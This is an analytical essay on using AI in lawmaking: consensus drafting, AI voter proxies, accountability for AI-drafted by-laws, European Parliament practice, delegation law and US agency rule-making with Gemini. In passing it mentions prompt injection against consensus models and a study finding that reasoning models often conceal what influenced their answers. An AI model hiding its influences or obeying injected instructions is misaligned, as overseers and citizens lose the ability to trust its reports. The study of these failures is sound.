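Other projects try to find common ground. In Democratic Policy Development, by Konya and colleagues, participants read a guide to the issue, discuss it online, write statements and vote on one another's. Software estimates how each person would vote on the statements they haven't seen, and a language model summarises those that divide people least, then drafts policies from the summaries. Organisers choose some of the drafts, experts refine them, participants argue for and against them, and members of the public vote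 on each policy and on the whole set. The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024, also drafts statements for groups to agree on.

Lazar and Manuali suspect that such statements win support partly by being vague. Nearly everyone in the city might support "The charge should be fair to everyone who needs to drive", but it doesn't settle the price or any exemptions. They also point out that participants in these experiments had little at stake and were ready to compromise, unlike a shopkeeper who thinks the charge will ruin her. Researchers could test for vagueness by asking people who endorse a statement what it implies for a particular case. People don't really agree if half of them think the statement supports a €6 charge and the other half think it supports €9.

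Lazar and Manuali also doubt that democracies suffer from a shortage of proposals. Their doubt is less convincing for detailed legislation. A by-law that sets a price, hours, boundaries and ten possible exemptions allows thousands of combinations, and councillors will discuss only a few. A model could find one that drivers, bus users and shopkeepers all prefer to the current rules. Some majority would probably prefer a different combination, but the model could still have found an improvement that nobody had thought of.

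### Representing

An AI proxy stands in for one citizen. In the city, each resident might answer twenty questions about traffic, money and air quality. When the council considers a new proposal, such as an €8 charge that exempts care workers, a model would use those answers to predict each resident's vote, and a program would count the predictions. Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues tried to train language models in this way on survey data from Brazil's 2022 election, so that the models could represent people in collective decisions. Jarrett and colleagues took a similar approach with what they call digital representatives.

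Lazar and Manuali thought that models could not yet predict and follow a person's judgements reliably. Newer models probably do better, but proxies with higher average accuracy can still get the majority view wrong. In an invented case, 55 per cent of residents support a proposal. If the proxies are right about 80 per cent of supporters and 80 per cent of opponents, they report 53 per cent support, and the proposal passes. If they are right about 75 per cent of supporters and 90 per cent of opponents, their average accuracy rises to 82 per cent, but they report only 46 per cent support, and the proposal fails. Any test of proxies therefore has to show whether their mistakes favour one side, both overall and within groups such as the young or the poor.

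It would be simpler for the council to poll residents. A random sample of 1,000 would measure support to within about three percentage points, without any predictions. Proxies make sense mainly when there are too many decisions to put to people, and in those cases few residents will notice if their proxy gets one wrong.

### Six democratic values

Lazar and Manuali judge all these uses by six values. Three matter in themselves. *Equality* means that everyone has the same right to contribute to the control of public power. *Authorisation* means that this control gives officials their mandate and makes them accountable. *Participation* means taking part in politics, which they connect with civic virtue. The other three matter for their effects. *Conciliation* lets people with opposing interests compromise and gives losers a reason to accept defeat, *transformation* changes people's views through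 contact with those who disagree, and *collective intelligence* improves decisions by pooling what people know.

They conclude that accurate summaries would serve these values because officials could absorb more of what citizens tell them. They also think AI moderators for online discussions would be mostly harmless, though they believe democracies lack willing participants more than moderators. They object much more strongly to letting a model aggregate opinions or represent voters, mainly because of its opacity, the position of people on the losing side, and the treatment of preferences as fixed.

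A language model is more opaque than an ordinary voting rule. Anyone with the ballots can recount a majority vote, but a model that writes a consensus statement may produce a different one on a second run, and nobody can trace how it got from the residents' views to the text. Someone might also hide an instruction to the model inside a submission, which is known as prompt injection.

Designers can avoid much of this problem by separating the writing of options from the counting of ratings. A model may draft twenty options by a process nobody can explain, as long as residents rate them and a published formula picks the winner. Judging by Du's experiment, current models could probably do the counting too, but a spreadsheet can do it without the risk. The model still chooses the options, though a council could limit that power by letting residents add their own.

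Relying on a model is a problem for the losing side even when the model is right. A driver who loses a council vote can see that she lost and can campaign to reverse the result. If a model predicts that most residents would prefer €9, she has no evidence of this beyond the model's output. Lazar and Manuali argue that a procedure for settling conflicts must be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. They think that majority voting with constitutional protections meets this standard and that language models do not, and perhaps never will.

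Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) make a more hopeful proposal in *Democratic AI is Possible*. Contributors include Konya and Flynn Devine, who worked on two of the projects that Lazar and Manuali discuss. They address how to govern AI rather than lawmaking in general, and rely mainly on deliberation by representative groups of citizens. They describe a ladder of powers that an authority can give to such a process. At the bottom, the process only informs the authority. Higher up, its decision takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it, and above that the decision is binding. They add that moving up is risky unless the process is representative, resistant to manipulation and understandable to outsiders.

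The losers' objection has little force against a process that only informs the council. The driver has to accept the council's vote, not the model's statement, and she can help elect a different council. Her objection is much stronger if the model's choice becomes law unless councillors stop it, since busy councillors may let it through without much thought. Konya and colleagues' project largely avoids this problem by ending with a public vote, so people who dislike the resulting policy were outvoted by other people, whatever the model did earlier in the process.

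Lazar and Manuali's remaining objection to proxies, that preferences change, is the hardest to answer. A proxy built from last year's survey reflects what its owner thought then. New surveys would correct for that, as Lazar and Manuali acknowledge, but people also change their minds by meeting someone on the other side. A driver who hears a nurse describe her child's asthma may decide that €9 is bearable, and the nurse may learn what the charge would do to a plumber. They don't have this exchange when a program compares their survey answers. Proxies could also make decisions worse, because Condorcet's jury theorem depends on voters making largely independent mistakes, and thousands of proxies that run on one model may all make the same mistake.

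Proxies could debate each other and update their positions, but the driver's proxy might then vote for a charge she opposes because of an argument she has never heard. If its position stays fixed, it misses how a discussion might have changed her views. The proxy could instead bring her the argument and ask what she thinks, but then she is deliberating herself and might as well cast the vote. A proxy used this way would be close to the role Lazar and Manuali prefer for language models, which is to help citizens find information, understand official language and talk to one another, while the decision is still made through a procedure that people can inspect.

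## Who answers to voters for a rule that an AI drafted?

When a council adopts a by-law, the minutes record how each member voted, but a councillor may be unable to explain the rule she voted for, and voters may never ask her to. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007) gives a definition that helps to locate such gaps. Under it, an actor is accountable to a forum if the actor owes the forum an account of what it did and why, the forum can question the actor and judge the conduct, and consequences may follow.

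The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist. Consequences range from a fine to a ruined reputation. Bovens excludes publishing information and consultation, though both are often treated as accountability. Publishing information doesn't guarantee that anyone in particular will examine it, and consultation comes before a decision, while people account for their conduct afterwards. Under this definition, a council that posts a draft by-law online and sorts the replies with software has not yet answered to anyone.

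A language model can explain a rule and answer questions about it. But voters cannot remove the model from office, and if the council cancels the contract, the vendor bears the loss. The actor who answers to voters for an AI-drafted rule therefore has to be a person or body that used the model.

### One clause, from prompt to election

Suppose the council has settled on a €6 charge and an exemption for people who live in the centre. An aide asks a language model to turn this into a by-law. The aide does not say who counts as a resident, so the model defines a resident as the registered keeper of a vehicle at an address inside the zone. The definition is sensible and easy to check, but it excludes 2,000 of the 20,000 drivers who live in the centre, because they use a leased car, an employer's van or a car in a parent's name. One of them, a care worker who drives every weekday, will pay about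 €120 a month.

The council's lawyer confirms that the clause is valid. The councillors debate the price for three hours and then pass all forty pages by 38 votes to 22. The first bills go out a month later, and the next election is two years away.

| Element | What it requires here | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Someone who chose the definition | The aide accepted it without thinking, and the councillors never noticed it |
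| Explanation | The reason for using the vehicle register | Nobody had a reason at the time, so the aide asks the model for one afterwards |
| Questioning | A resident, journalist or opponent asks about the clause | Until the bills arrive, none of them knows there is anything to ask |
| Judgement | Voters decide whether the exclusion is fair | They cannot tell a deliberate policy from an accident |
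| Consequences | Voters can punish or reward the councillors | Each voter has one vote for a whole term's record, and 2,000 people in a city of half a million rarely decide an election |

The same process does little to weaken accountability for the price, because the councillors debated it in public and voters know what each of them wanted. AI drafting mainly weakens accountability for the choices that the instructions left open.

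The care worker can still complain, and the council may fix the definition within weeks. But this kind of accountability depends on a mistake hurting people who notice it. If the definition had been too generous, every other resident would have lost a few cents and nobody would have complained. Estonia's gambling-tax error, which people made without AI, was similar in that the casinos that benefited had no reason to complain.

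### Approval without scrutiny

The European Parliament has had similar trouble on a larger scale. By the summer of 2026, about 2,100 people, roughly 20 per cent of its staff, were using AI every day, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament is building its own AI*. Several committee chairs warned that members (MEPs) and their assistants were relying on it to draft amendments. The signs included a surge in amendments that needed translation, a recognisable style and occasional references to nonexistent laws.

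At an event on AI on 4 November 2026, the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, told members that whatever tools they use, the responsibility stays with those whom voters elected. *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Politico's report of the event. Metsola also said that drafting an amendment with AI cannot replace a real debate with colleagues, and that AI research cannot replace the judgement a hard decision needs. The secretary-general, Alessandro Chiocchetti, who runs the administration, described an MEP who had asked an AI tool for legal advice and received a wrong answer. The Parliament's lawyers took two days just to prove ChatGPT wrong, he said in remarks quoted in AGI's *Metsola mette in guardia gli eurodeputati* (2026).

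The invented laws are probably the smaller problem. A program can compare every citation with a legal database in seconds, and better models should make fewer such errors. The two days are more worrying because they suggest a wrong answer can take far longer to disprove than to produce. If 50 of 5,000 amendments each needed that much work, the lawyers would need 100 working days. The US House's drafting lawyers face a similar imbalance. Even conscientious people under such pressure will approve texts they have not properly examined.

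More accurate models will relieve some of the pressure, but they will also make fewer of the obvious errors, such as citations to imaginary laws, that show nobody checked the text. The definition of "resident" gives no such warning because it contains no error for a lawyer to find. Reviewers of a finished draft tend to ask whether the text is acceptable and may not think of the alternatives it left out. A council could reduce this risk by telling the model to list every choice the instructions left open, with at least one alternative for each. Du's experiment suggests that models will do this when users want to make the choice themselves.

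AI may also be weakening written questions, one of the ways MEPs hold the European Commission, the EU's executive, to account. Update EU's *AI píše pozměňovací návrhy i otázky pro Evropskou komisi* relays claims by unnamed sources that members use AI to inflate their number of questions and that the Commission uses AI to answer them. Metsola had earlier voiced the suspicion about the Commission at a closed meeting, according to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană, bănuită că foloseşte ChatGPT pentru a răspunde europarlamentarilor*. A Commission spokesperson declined to discuss the meeting but said that officials use AI to route questions and find earlier answers, and are not allowed to copy generated text into public documents.

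This evidence is thin because it consists mostly of anonymous remarks. If the claims are true, though, a member could submit a question she has barely considered and receive a reply that no official has thought about, and the Commission would still formally have accounted for itself.

### Many hands

When the care worker asks who is responsible for her bill, everyone involved has a truthful excuse. The councillors relied on the aide, who relied on the software and asked a lawyer to check the result. The lawyer's job was only to check that the clause was valid, and the lawyer did that. The vendor's contract makes the customer responsible for reviewing what the model writes. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty in assigning responsibility "the problem of many hands". AI adds to the problem because it shapes the text but can't be held accountable for it.

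A legal rule can settle who has to take the blame. Metsola and Albania's Constitutional Court give much the same answer, that whoever holds the power remains responsible, whatever tool they used. This is a good rule because citizens know where to complain and officials have a reason to check. But it cannot make anyone understand the clause. A councillor may accept full responsibility for the definition of "resident" and still be unable to say why it leaves out leased cars. With sixty councillors sharing the blame, each also has little reason to check any particular clause. The council could assign every part of a by-law to a named member who has to defend it in debate.

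The vendor of the drafting software does not answer to voters. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, discusses COMPAS, a commercial program whose workings are secret and which informs American courts' decisions about whom to detain before trial. Influencing such decisions in many jurisdictions at once used to require legislation or court action. Now the head of the company can do it by telling engineers to favor one understanding of fairness over another. Drafting software could concentrate power in the same way. If 300 cities used one model, a change in its training could alter how it usually defines "resident" in drafts for all of them. Each council could still reject the wording, but most would have no reason to notice that it had changed.

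### The argument for publicity

Lazar's publicity requirement would rule out an arrangement in which citizens could not discover any of this. His argument for it has roughly these steps:

1. Power over other people threatens their freedom and equality. Unless the moral need is overwhelming, those who hold power must therefore use it by proper procedures and have a right to use it.
2. Proper procedures include limits that citizens can enforce, and citizens cannot enforce a limit if they cannot tell whether officials respect it.
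3. The right to use power comes from the authorisation of the people. Authorisation resembles consent: people must know what they are agreeing to, and whether the agreement still holds, so that they can withdraw it.
4. So reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell whether officials use power properly and have a right to it.
5. They can tell only if they can learn how officials reach decisions and who takes part.
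6. So officials must be able to explain their decisions, including what any software contributed.

The point about enforcing limits is hard to dispute. The claim that authority requires authorisation is more open to challenge, since someone who accepts Raz's account of authority would ask instead whether following the rule helps people act on the reasons they already have. Lazar's claim that officials treat you as an equal only if you can tell that they do also seems too strong. An office may have handled a driver's application fairly and later lost the file, and losing it did not make the earlier treatment unequal. But the argument does not need this claim, because enforcing limits already requires some publicity.

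Lazar argues that officials must be able to explain a decision when the community asks, though they do not have to explain every decision to every citizen. On sensitive matters such as military AI, they can explain their decisions privately to the public's representatives. Lazar also asks for an audit trail from each decision back to the people who authorised it.

A voter can trace the €6 price from the bill to the by-law, the council's vote and the last election. The definition of "resident" has the same formal trail, but nobody along it knowingly chose that definition. The councillors are like people who sign a contract without reading it. Their signature normally binds them, but it is poor evidence that they agreed to every clause. Lazar treats legitimacy and authority as matters of degree, which fits this case. The definition is valid law and the council had the right to enact it, but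 it has a weaker claim than the price to reflect a decision by the people's representatives.

### Can a model's reasons satisfy it?

Suppose the aide asks the model why it used the vehicle register and gets the answer that the register provides an objective test and prevents false claims of residence. This may well be a good reason, but it is what Lazar calls a "mere justification", which shows that a decision is acceptable but not how or why it came about. Nobody on the council weighed fraud against fairness to people with leased cars.

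The reply may not describe what happened inside the model either. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested whether models reveal what influenced their answers. The researchers put hints in questions and looked at cases in which the model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both models are old now, and newer ones may disclose such influences more often. But even an accurate report would not give the care worker what she needs, because the model has no mandate from voters and its reasons become the council's only if councillors adopt them.

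Lazar considers the objection that his standard would condemn human government too, since people also invent reasons after the fact. He replies that institutions can explain a decision without knowing what anyone was thinking. They can show which procedure they followed, what evidence they used, what reasons they gave and who had the right to decide.

Under this reply, councils can also use AI and still meet the requirement by keeping the aide's instructions, each draft, every later change and the name of the person who approved it. Few conversations between a councillor and a lobbyist leave such a complete record. With that record, the model's account of its own reasons would matter much less.

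Lazar also wants explanations to show whether a small change would have produced a different decision. The council could test this by giving the model the same instructions twenty times. If eleven drafts defined residents by the vehicle register and nine by home address, the definition was close to a coin toss, and the councillors should choose it themselves. Twenty identical drafts would show that the definition didn't just happen to come up in one run, though it could still be unfair.

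The timing of a justification also matters. If a councillor presents the anti-fraud argument before the vote, her colleagues can reject it, even if a model suggested it to her. If the aide gets the same argument after the care worker complains, the council can only use it to defend a choice it has already made. Courts often require agencies to give reasons for their rules, but legislatures usually don't have to.

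### Depending on experts

Suppose the council published everything, including a technical analysis of why the model wrote what it did. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* (2025) argues that such disclosure creates a new dependence on experts. The paper discusses systems that help governments decide individual cases, such as software that scores the risk to a child at home. People often explain such a system by building a simpler model that imitates it, and someone has to judge what the simpler model can safely leave out. Laypeople cannot check that judgement. Officials often cannot either, so they hire experts, frequently from the company that built the system. Those experts can then choose what the public hears, though voters cannot remove them.

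Pamuk also objects to explanations that only tell people what to change. The care worker might learn that she would be exempt if the car were in her own name. That is useful, but it treats her lease as the problem when she might want to challenge the council's definition. If she cannot afford €120 a month, she has little choice but to follow the advice.

In place of both, Pamuk wants officials to justify the whole system to the public in moral and political terms, including who benefits and who loses. In the city, the council would have to announce that the exemption covers 18,000 of the 20,000 drivers who live in the centre, and explain why having simple checks justifies charging the other 2,000. Residents could dispute that explanation without knowing how a language model works.

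Her proposal suits legislation even better than it suits risk scores. People can read a by-law and judge its definition without examining the model that wrote it. They still need experts to count the leased cars, however, and if the vendor owns the data, the council depends on the vendor again. Letting opposition councillors and outside researchers use the data would help. A good justification also doesn't show who chose the rule, so Lazar's audit trail is still necessary, but it can be a plain list of names and decisions that anyone can follow.

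### Bills that legislators have not read

Much of this would be a problem even without AI. Legislators have long voted on texts they had not read, written by staff or lobbyists. *Copy, Paste, Legislate*, a 2019 investigation by USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, used software to compare nearly a million state and federal bills with known "model bills", which companies and advocacy groups write for legislators to introduce. Over eight years, legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from such models, and more than 2,100 became law. If those laws are legitimate, it is hard to see why a chatbot's involvement should make another law illegitimate.

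This is a good reply to anyone who thinks legislators must write or read every word they vote on. Chiocchetti came close to that view when he said that people should write, check and be willing to defend every text the Parliament votes on. Checking and defending a text matter much more than writing it. Parliaments divide their work, so a member who hasn't read a tax bill may reasonably follow colleagues on the committee who have. This division of labour requires somebody answerable to voters to understand each part. A copied bill can meet this condition if its sponsor has studied it, and so can an AI-drafted one.

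The comparison does not show that the existing practice is acceptable, though. Many readers found the 2019 figures troubling because they had not known who was writing their laws. A legislator who introduces a lobbyist's bill without understanding it fails Bovens's test at the explanation stage, as the aide's councillor does.

When an AI model supplies a definition that nobody requested, there may be no one to call as a witness and no interest to expose. If a lobbyist drafted the text, a committee can call the lobbyist to testify, and voters who learn who paid for the bill can guess whose interests it serves. Legislative staff usually know what their member wants and have to face her if they get it wrong.

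AI could also make ordinary lobbying harder to trace. Reporters have caught copied bills because the wording matched. A lobbyist can now ask a model to reword one bill for each of the fifty states, and a program that looks for matching text will miss most of the versions. Newer software could compare what the bills would do, but similar effects are much weaker evidence of a common author than matching text.

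The effect on volume is less clear. Officials in Brussels report a surge in amendments, but Decker found no increase in the number of bills per member of Congress. Perhaps AI increases volume most where members can submit another text with almost no effort.

AI can also help legislators who don't have time to read drafts. A councillor could ask a model which residents of the centre would not get the exemption, and she would probably learn about the leased cars before the vote. Ideally, she would use a different model from the one that drafted the by-law, since the same model may miss the same thing twice.

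### What disclosure would add

Under rules from April 2024, the European Parliament requires its staff to label work they produce with AI. MEPs have no such duty for their amendments, questions or speeches. If the aim is to help voters, the rule should cover members before staff, because only members answer to the electorate, while staff answer to their superiors. The Irish MEP Barry Andrews told Politico that he sees drafting these texts as one of the "core democratic functions" voters chose him to perform. Anyone who agrees would want to know which members leave that drafting to a chatbot.

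The new guidelines Chiocchetti announced call for being open about using AI, keeping sensitive material out of public tools, and checking everything before it goes out. He also wants anyone who reads a new regulation to be able to trace who decided it and hold them to account. To bind MEPs, the Parliament may have to amend its rules of procedure, which would involve its constitutional affairs committee.

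The Parliament then adopted a resolution on AI on 12 November, by 405 votes to 133 with 60 abstentions. The resolution opposes purely automated political decisions and any use of AI to replace human political responsibility, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. It is not binding, according to TRT Haber's *Avrupa Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka kullanımına denetim çağrısı*. By early December, there was no sign that the Parliament had adopted a disclosure duty for MEPs.

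A duty to label AI-assisted texts would be worth having, but it would not achieve much by itself. Members might ignore it when disclosure would embarrass them. If they all complied, most amendments might soon carry the same label, and voters would learn little from it about any one of them. A label on the city's forty-page by-law would not have helped the care worker. Whether an AI or a person had drafted the clause, she needed one sentence before the vote, under a councillor's name, stating that the exemption does not cover people who drive leased cars and company vans.

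## What limits does the law already place on delegated rule-making?

Ministries and agencies make far more binding rules than legislatures do. A parliament may require trains to be safe, and unelected officials then decide how often a railway must inspect its brakes. If people can accept those officials' rules as legitimate, perhaps they could accept an AI system's rules under the same conditions.

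### Locke's objection

John Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689) argued that a legislature cannot hand over its work at all, because it holds its power on loan. The people agreed to obey laws made by the persons they chose and in the way they set out. That grant is "to make Laws, and not to make Legislators", so lawmakers who appoint other lawmakers are using a power that nobody gave them. Similarly, a woman who authorises a friend to sell her house has not authorised him to pass the job to a stranger.

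Under Locke's argument, a council that votes on a by-law has made a law, even if software drafted every word. But if the council lets software set any charge for any purpose, it has made a legislator. The argument is less helpful for the many cases in between, where lawmakers set the aim and someone else fills in the details.

Locke's argument also depends on the terms on which the people grant lawmakers their power. If the people adopt a constitution that allows delegation, the delegates' authority comes from the people. By the same reasoning, a constitution could authorise an AI system to make rules, though Locke's other limits would still apply. He required lawmakers to govern by settled, published laws, and a charge that changes unpredictably every night would hardly meet that requirement. He also held that nobody may levy a tax without the consent of the majority or its representatives.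 The most recent American case on delegation centred on this second requirement.

### The American test

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, but since 1928 the Supreme Court has let Congress leave decisions to agencies as long as the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide them. Judges generally ask whether Congress has made clear what policy the agency must pursue and where its power ends. They also ask whether the standards are definite enough for courts and the public to tell if the agency has followed them. Congress must give more guidance to an agency that can affect the whole economy than to one that defines "grain elevator". The test is lenient, and according to the Harvard Law Review's comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court has used it to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935.

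The case concerned a charge that appears on most American phone bills. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telephone companies to subsidise service for poor households, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress set neither a rate nor a cap. Every quarter, the FCC works out the share of revenue that each company must pay:

$$\text{contribution factor} = \frac{\text{projected cost of the programmes}}{\text{projected revenue of all contributing companies}}$$

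For the first quarter of 2022 the factor was 25.2 per cent, so a company that expected $100 million in revenue owed $25.2 million, which it could pass on to customers. Consumers' Research, a non-profit, argued that Congress had unlawfully given away its power to tax.

The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) upheld the scheme by six votes to three. The majority held that Congress had made the main choices by specifying whom to help, limiting the subsidies to services that are essential, affordable and widely used, and telling the FCC to raise enough money for that and no more. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, pointed out that the factor had risen from under 4 per cent in 1998 to nearly 37 per cent in 2025 without any change in the statute, though he conceded that shrinking phone revenue explained part of the rise. He also thought the statute's factors and principles were too different to weigh against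 one another, and compared the task to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. A city creates the same problem when it tells software to balance delay, pollution and hardship without saying how much each matters.

The part of the ruling most relevant to AI concerns the FCC's use of a private company. This company, a non-profit owned by an association of telephone companies, prepares the projections and sends them to the FCC for approval. The challengers said that the FCC was rubber-stamping the results. The Court replied that it is enough that a private body's recommendations cannot take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given", and that the legal question does not depend on how often the agency changes them. The majority added that a lack of corrections may only mean that the two bodies settle their differences before the formal submission, or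 that the task is so narrow that there is little to dispute.

By that standard, an agency that approved fifty AI drafts out of fifty would still hold the power to decide. Bresciani and Palmirani's formal test gives the same result. But the Court also relied on limits that a drafting model may not have. The corporation may not make policy, and it must ask the FCC what to do when a rule is unclear. Anyone who objects to one of its actions can have the FCC consider the matter afresh. The model that defined "resident" for the city filled a gap in its instructions instead of flagging it.

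Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority but raised a concern about accountability. Voters can blame the president for the rules of an agency the president controls. But when Congress delegates to an agency whose heads the president cannot freely dismiss, he asked, "Whom do the people blame"? As one remedy, he considered requiring such agencies to submit their rules to Congress for approval. An AI system that no elected official could overrule would raise the same objection, and it would also have no agency head to summon.

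American courts are unlikely to tighten the constitutional test soon. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, argues that the Supreme Court is losing interest in a stricter test, most likely because it has found other ways to restrain agencies. Judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and they expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency to decide questions of major importance. A court is therefore more likely to reject an AI-drafted rule because it goes beyond the statute than because Congress delegated too much.

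### Stricter limits in Germany and the EU

Germany has reason to be stricter, because the Enabling Act of 1933 let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The Basic Law of 1949 makes a similar transfer of power much harder. Under Article 80, parliament may authorise only the federal government, a federal minister or the state governments to issue binding rules, as the chapter *Art. 80 GG* explains. The authorising law must state the content, purpose and extent of the power, and each rule must cite the law that authorises it.

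The Federal Constitutional Court has developed several formulas for deciding whether an authorisation is specific enough. Under its foreseeability formula, citizens must be able to tell from the statute when officials will use the power and roughly what rules to expect. Under its autonomous decision formula, parliament must itself decide which questions the officials may regulate, within what limits and to what end. According to the English text of the Basic Law on Legislationline, a minority of one quarter of the Bundestag's members can get these limits enforced by asking the court to decide whether a law is constitutional.

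Article 80 of Germany's Basic Law lists everyone who may receive the power to issue regulations, so the German parliament could not give that power to an AI system without amending the Basic Law. The list does not prevent a minister from signing any regulation an AI system writes.

Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (consolidated text, European Union, 2016), EU lawmakers may let the Commission supplement or amend only the "non-essential elements" of a law. They must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power, and can reserve the right to revoke it or to block a rule before it takes effect. Every rule made this way must have the word "delegated" in its title, so readers can see that the legislature did not write it.

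The veto is hard to use because Parliament can object only by a majority of all its members, 361 of 720, however many attend. An absent member therefore helps the rule to pass. If the Commission used AI to produce many more delegated rules, members would have less time for each one, and more of the rules would probably take effect because nobody had organised a majority against them.

The city council's by-law shows how these tests differ, although they do not bind the council. Suppose the council lets the software set any price from €4 to €10 and grant exemptions, as long as traffic falls by 15 per cent with "the least hardship". An American court would probably find an intelligible principle in that. A German court might accept the price range, since a driver can see the maximum price, but object that she cannot tell whether a care worker counts as a hardship case. Under the EU's test,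 the choice of who has to pay looks essential, so the council should make it. The German and European tests are better suited to AI because they require lawmakers to settle the contested choices before they delegate. Gorsuch's complaint about lines and rocks applies most strongly when lawmakers have not settled those choices.

### How an American agency makes a rule

All three tests mainly concern the law that grants the power. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 also regulates how agencies use that power. The usual procedure, known as notice and comment, works as follows.

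1. The agency publishes a proposed rule and the legal authority for it. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews important proposals first.
2. Anyone may send in comments. To make this worthwhile, courts have required agencies to disclose the main data behind a proposal. In 1977 an appeals court refused to enforce a rule on smoked whitefish because officials had kept their scientific evidence to themselves and had not answered producers who said it would ruin their product.
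3. Officials consider the comments, revise the proposal and publish the final rule with an explanation. They must answer the significant objections, but they don't have to agree with them.
4. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later.
5. Someone whom the rule harms can ask a court to set it aside as "arbitrary" or "capricious".

In the last step, judges ask whether the agency considered what the statute told it to consider, whether it overlooked an important part of the problem, and whether its explanation fits the evidence. They do not ask whether they would have made the same rule. Lawyers call this hard-look review. An agency needs good reasons to remove a rule as well as to make one. In the leading case, from 1983, the Department of Transportation had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court ruled against the department because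 it had not considered requiring airbags alone.

Judges also hold the agency to the reasons it gave when it acted. As Caputo explains, the agency must give its true reasons and may not make up plausible ones afterwards.

An AI-drafted rule could fail at several of these stages. If the model invents a study, the public comments on evidence that does not exist, and the explanation for the rule loses its support when someone looks the study up. Software can easily catch this error, as it can with the nonexistent laws cited in the European Parliament.

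Missing an objection is harder to prevent. An engineer might explain, in one of 10,000 comments on a pipeline rule, that a required valve sticks in freezing weather. A tool that sorts comments by theme may file hers under "concerns about cost". If officials don't answer her, a court could find that they overlooked an important part of the problem. The risk is real, since the British transport department's tool missed themes in its blind test.

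The agency could also fail to consider an alternative, as it did with airbags. A model given the instruction "write a rule repealing the brake inspection requirement" will probably write one, and may not include the option of inspecting half as often, which might save most of the money and keep most of the safety. A careful official would ask the model for alternatives, but an official in a hurry may not consider the ones it lists.

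### Gemini at the Department of Transportation

In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to write federal regulations. The report drew on department records and interviews with six staff members. At a demonstration in December 2025, attended by more than 100 employees, the presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (2026), a commentary by Jordan Ascher, points out that legal and policy experts usually do that work.

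The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. He said it should take no more than 20 minutes to get a draft out of Gemini. According to notes of the meeting, he told colleagues that they did not need a perfect rule, or even a very good one. "We want good enough," he said, adding that they were "flooding the zone".

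There is a fair case for some use of AI in rule-making. Federal rules can take years, and people die waiting for those that would make trains or aircraft safer. An AI-written first draft does no harm if experts then spend months improving it. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, told ProPublica that it made sense to try the tools, but with a lot of scepticism.

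In the demonstration, the presenter typed in a few keywords suggested by the audience, and Gemini produced a document that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the rule. The presenter described most of what goes into the preambles of such notices as "word salad". But an agency uses the preamble to explain its reasoning to the public and, later, to a judge. If officials let a model fill it with text that nobody has thought about, they weaken the part of the document they would have to defend in court.

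When officials write a rule themselves, they often discover while drafting that two requirements conflict or that nobody knows how many trucks the rule covers. If they start with a finished text produced in 20 minutes, their job becomes proofreading, as one employee put it. The department also has fewer people to do that job, because it had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, after President Trump returned to office.

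It is unclear how far the department has gone. One employee said the department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished aviation rule. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" for a wider federal effort. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted this, and one called it "a marketing thing".

In a presentation leaked in July 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, proposed a larger plan to eliminate half of all federal regulations using AI. Software would draft the documents and attorneys would edit them. Voters who elect a president on a promise of deregulation have given some support to having fewer rules, but they have not considered whether to drop any particular brake inspection. After the airbag case, the agency also needs a reason for each repeal. A target of half makes officials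 likely to choose the repeals first and then have the model supply the reasons.

Speed also gives an agency an advantage over its critics. If the department publishes five times as many proposals, a small group of rail-safety campaigners has to answer five times as many, and cannot sue over all the bad ones. The campaigners can use AI too, but they would still need engineers to check its output.

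By the summer of 2026, the debate had turned to disclosure and legal risk. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported growing concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. Former federal officials warned that courts might overturn rules made with AI, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (SEJ, 2026), a summary of a 13 August Bloomberg report. They did not base this warning on a ruling against an AI-drafted rule.

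The same report describes how agencies use AI to analyse comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that classifies each commenter as supporting a proposed rule, opposing it or neutral. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. Sentiment is a strange thing to measure, because a rulemaking is not a vote. Someone who writes "I support this rule, but section 4 will delay oxygen deliveries to nursing homes" counts as a supporter, but the agency still has to answer her objection to section 4.

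Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI centre at the University of Florida, described a broader difficulty to Bloomberg. Agencies must show reasoned decision-making, but people generally cannot understand how current AI systems reach their conclusions. This is less serious when a model only drafts text, because a court reviews the agency's own reasons. It is much more serious when the agency treats a model's output as evidence. If officials rely on a tool to write that "most commenters foresaw no safety problem", they should be able to show that the tool is accurate.

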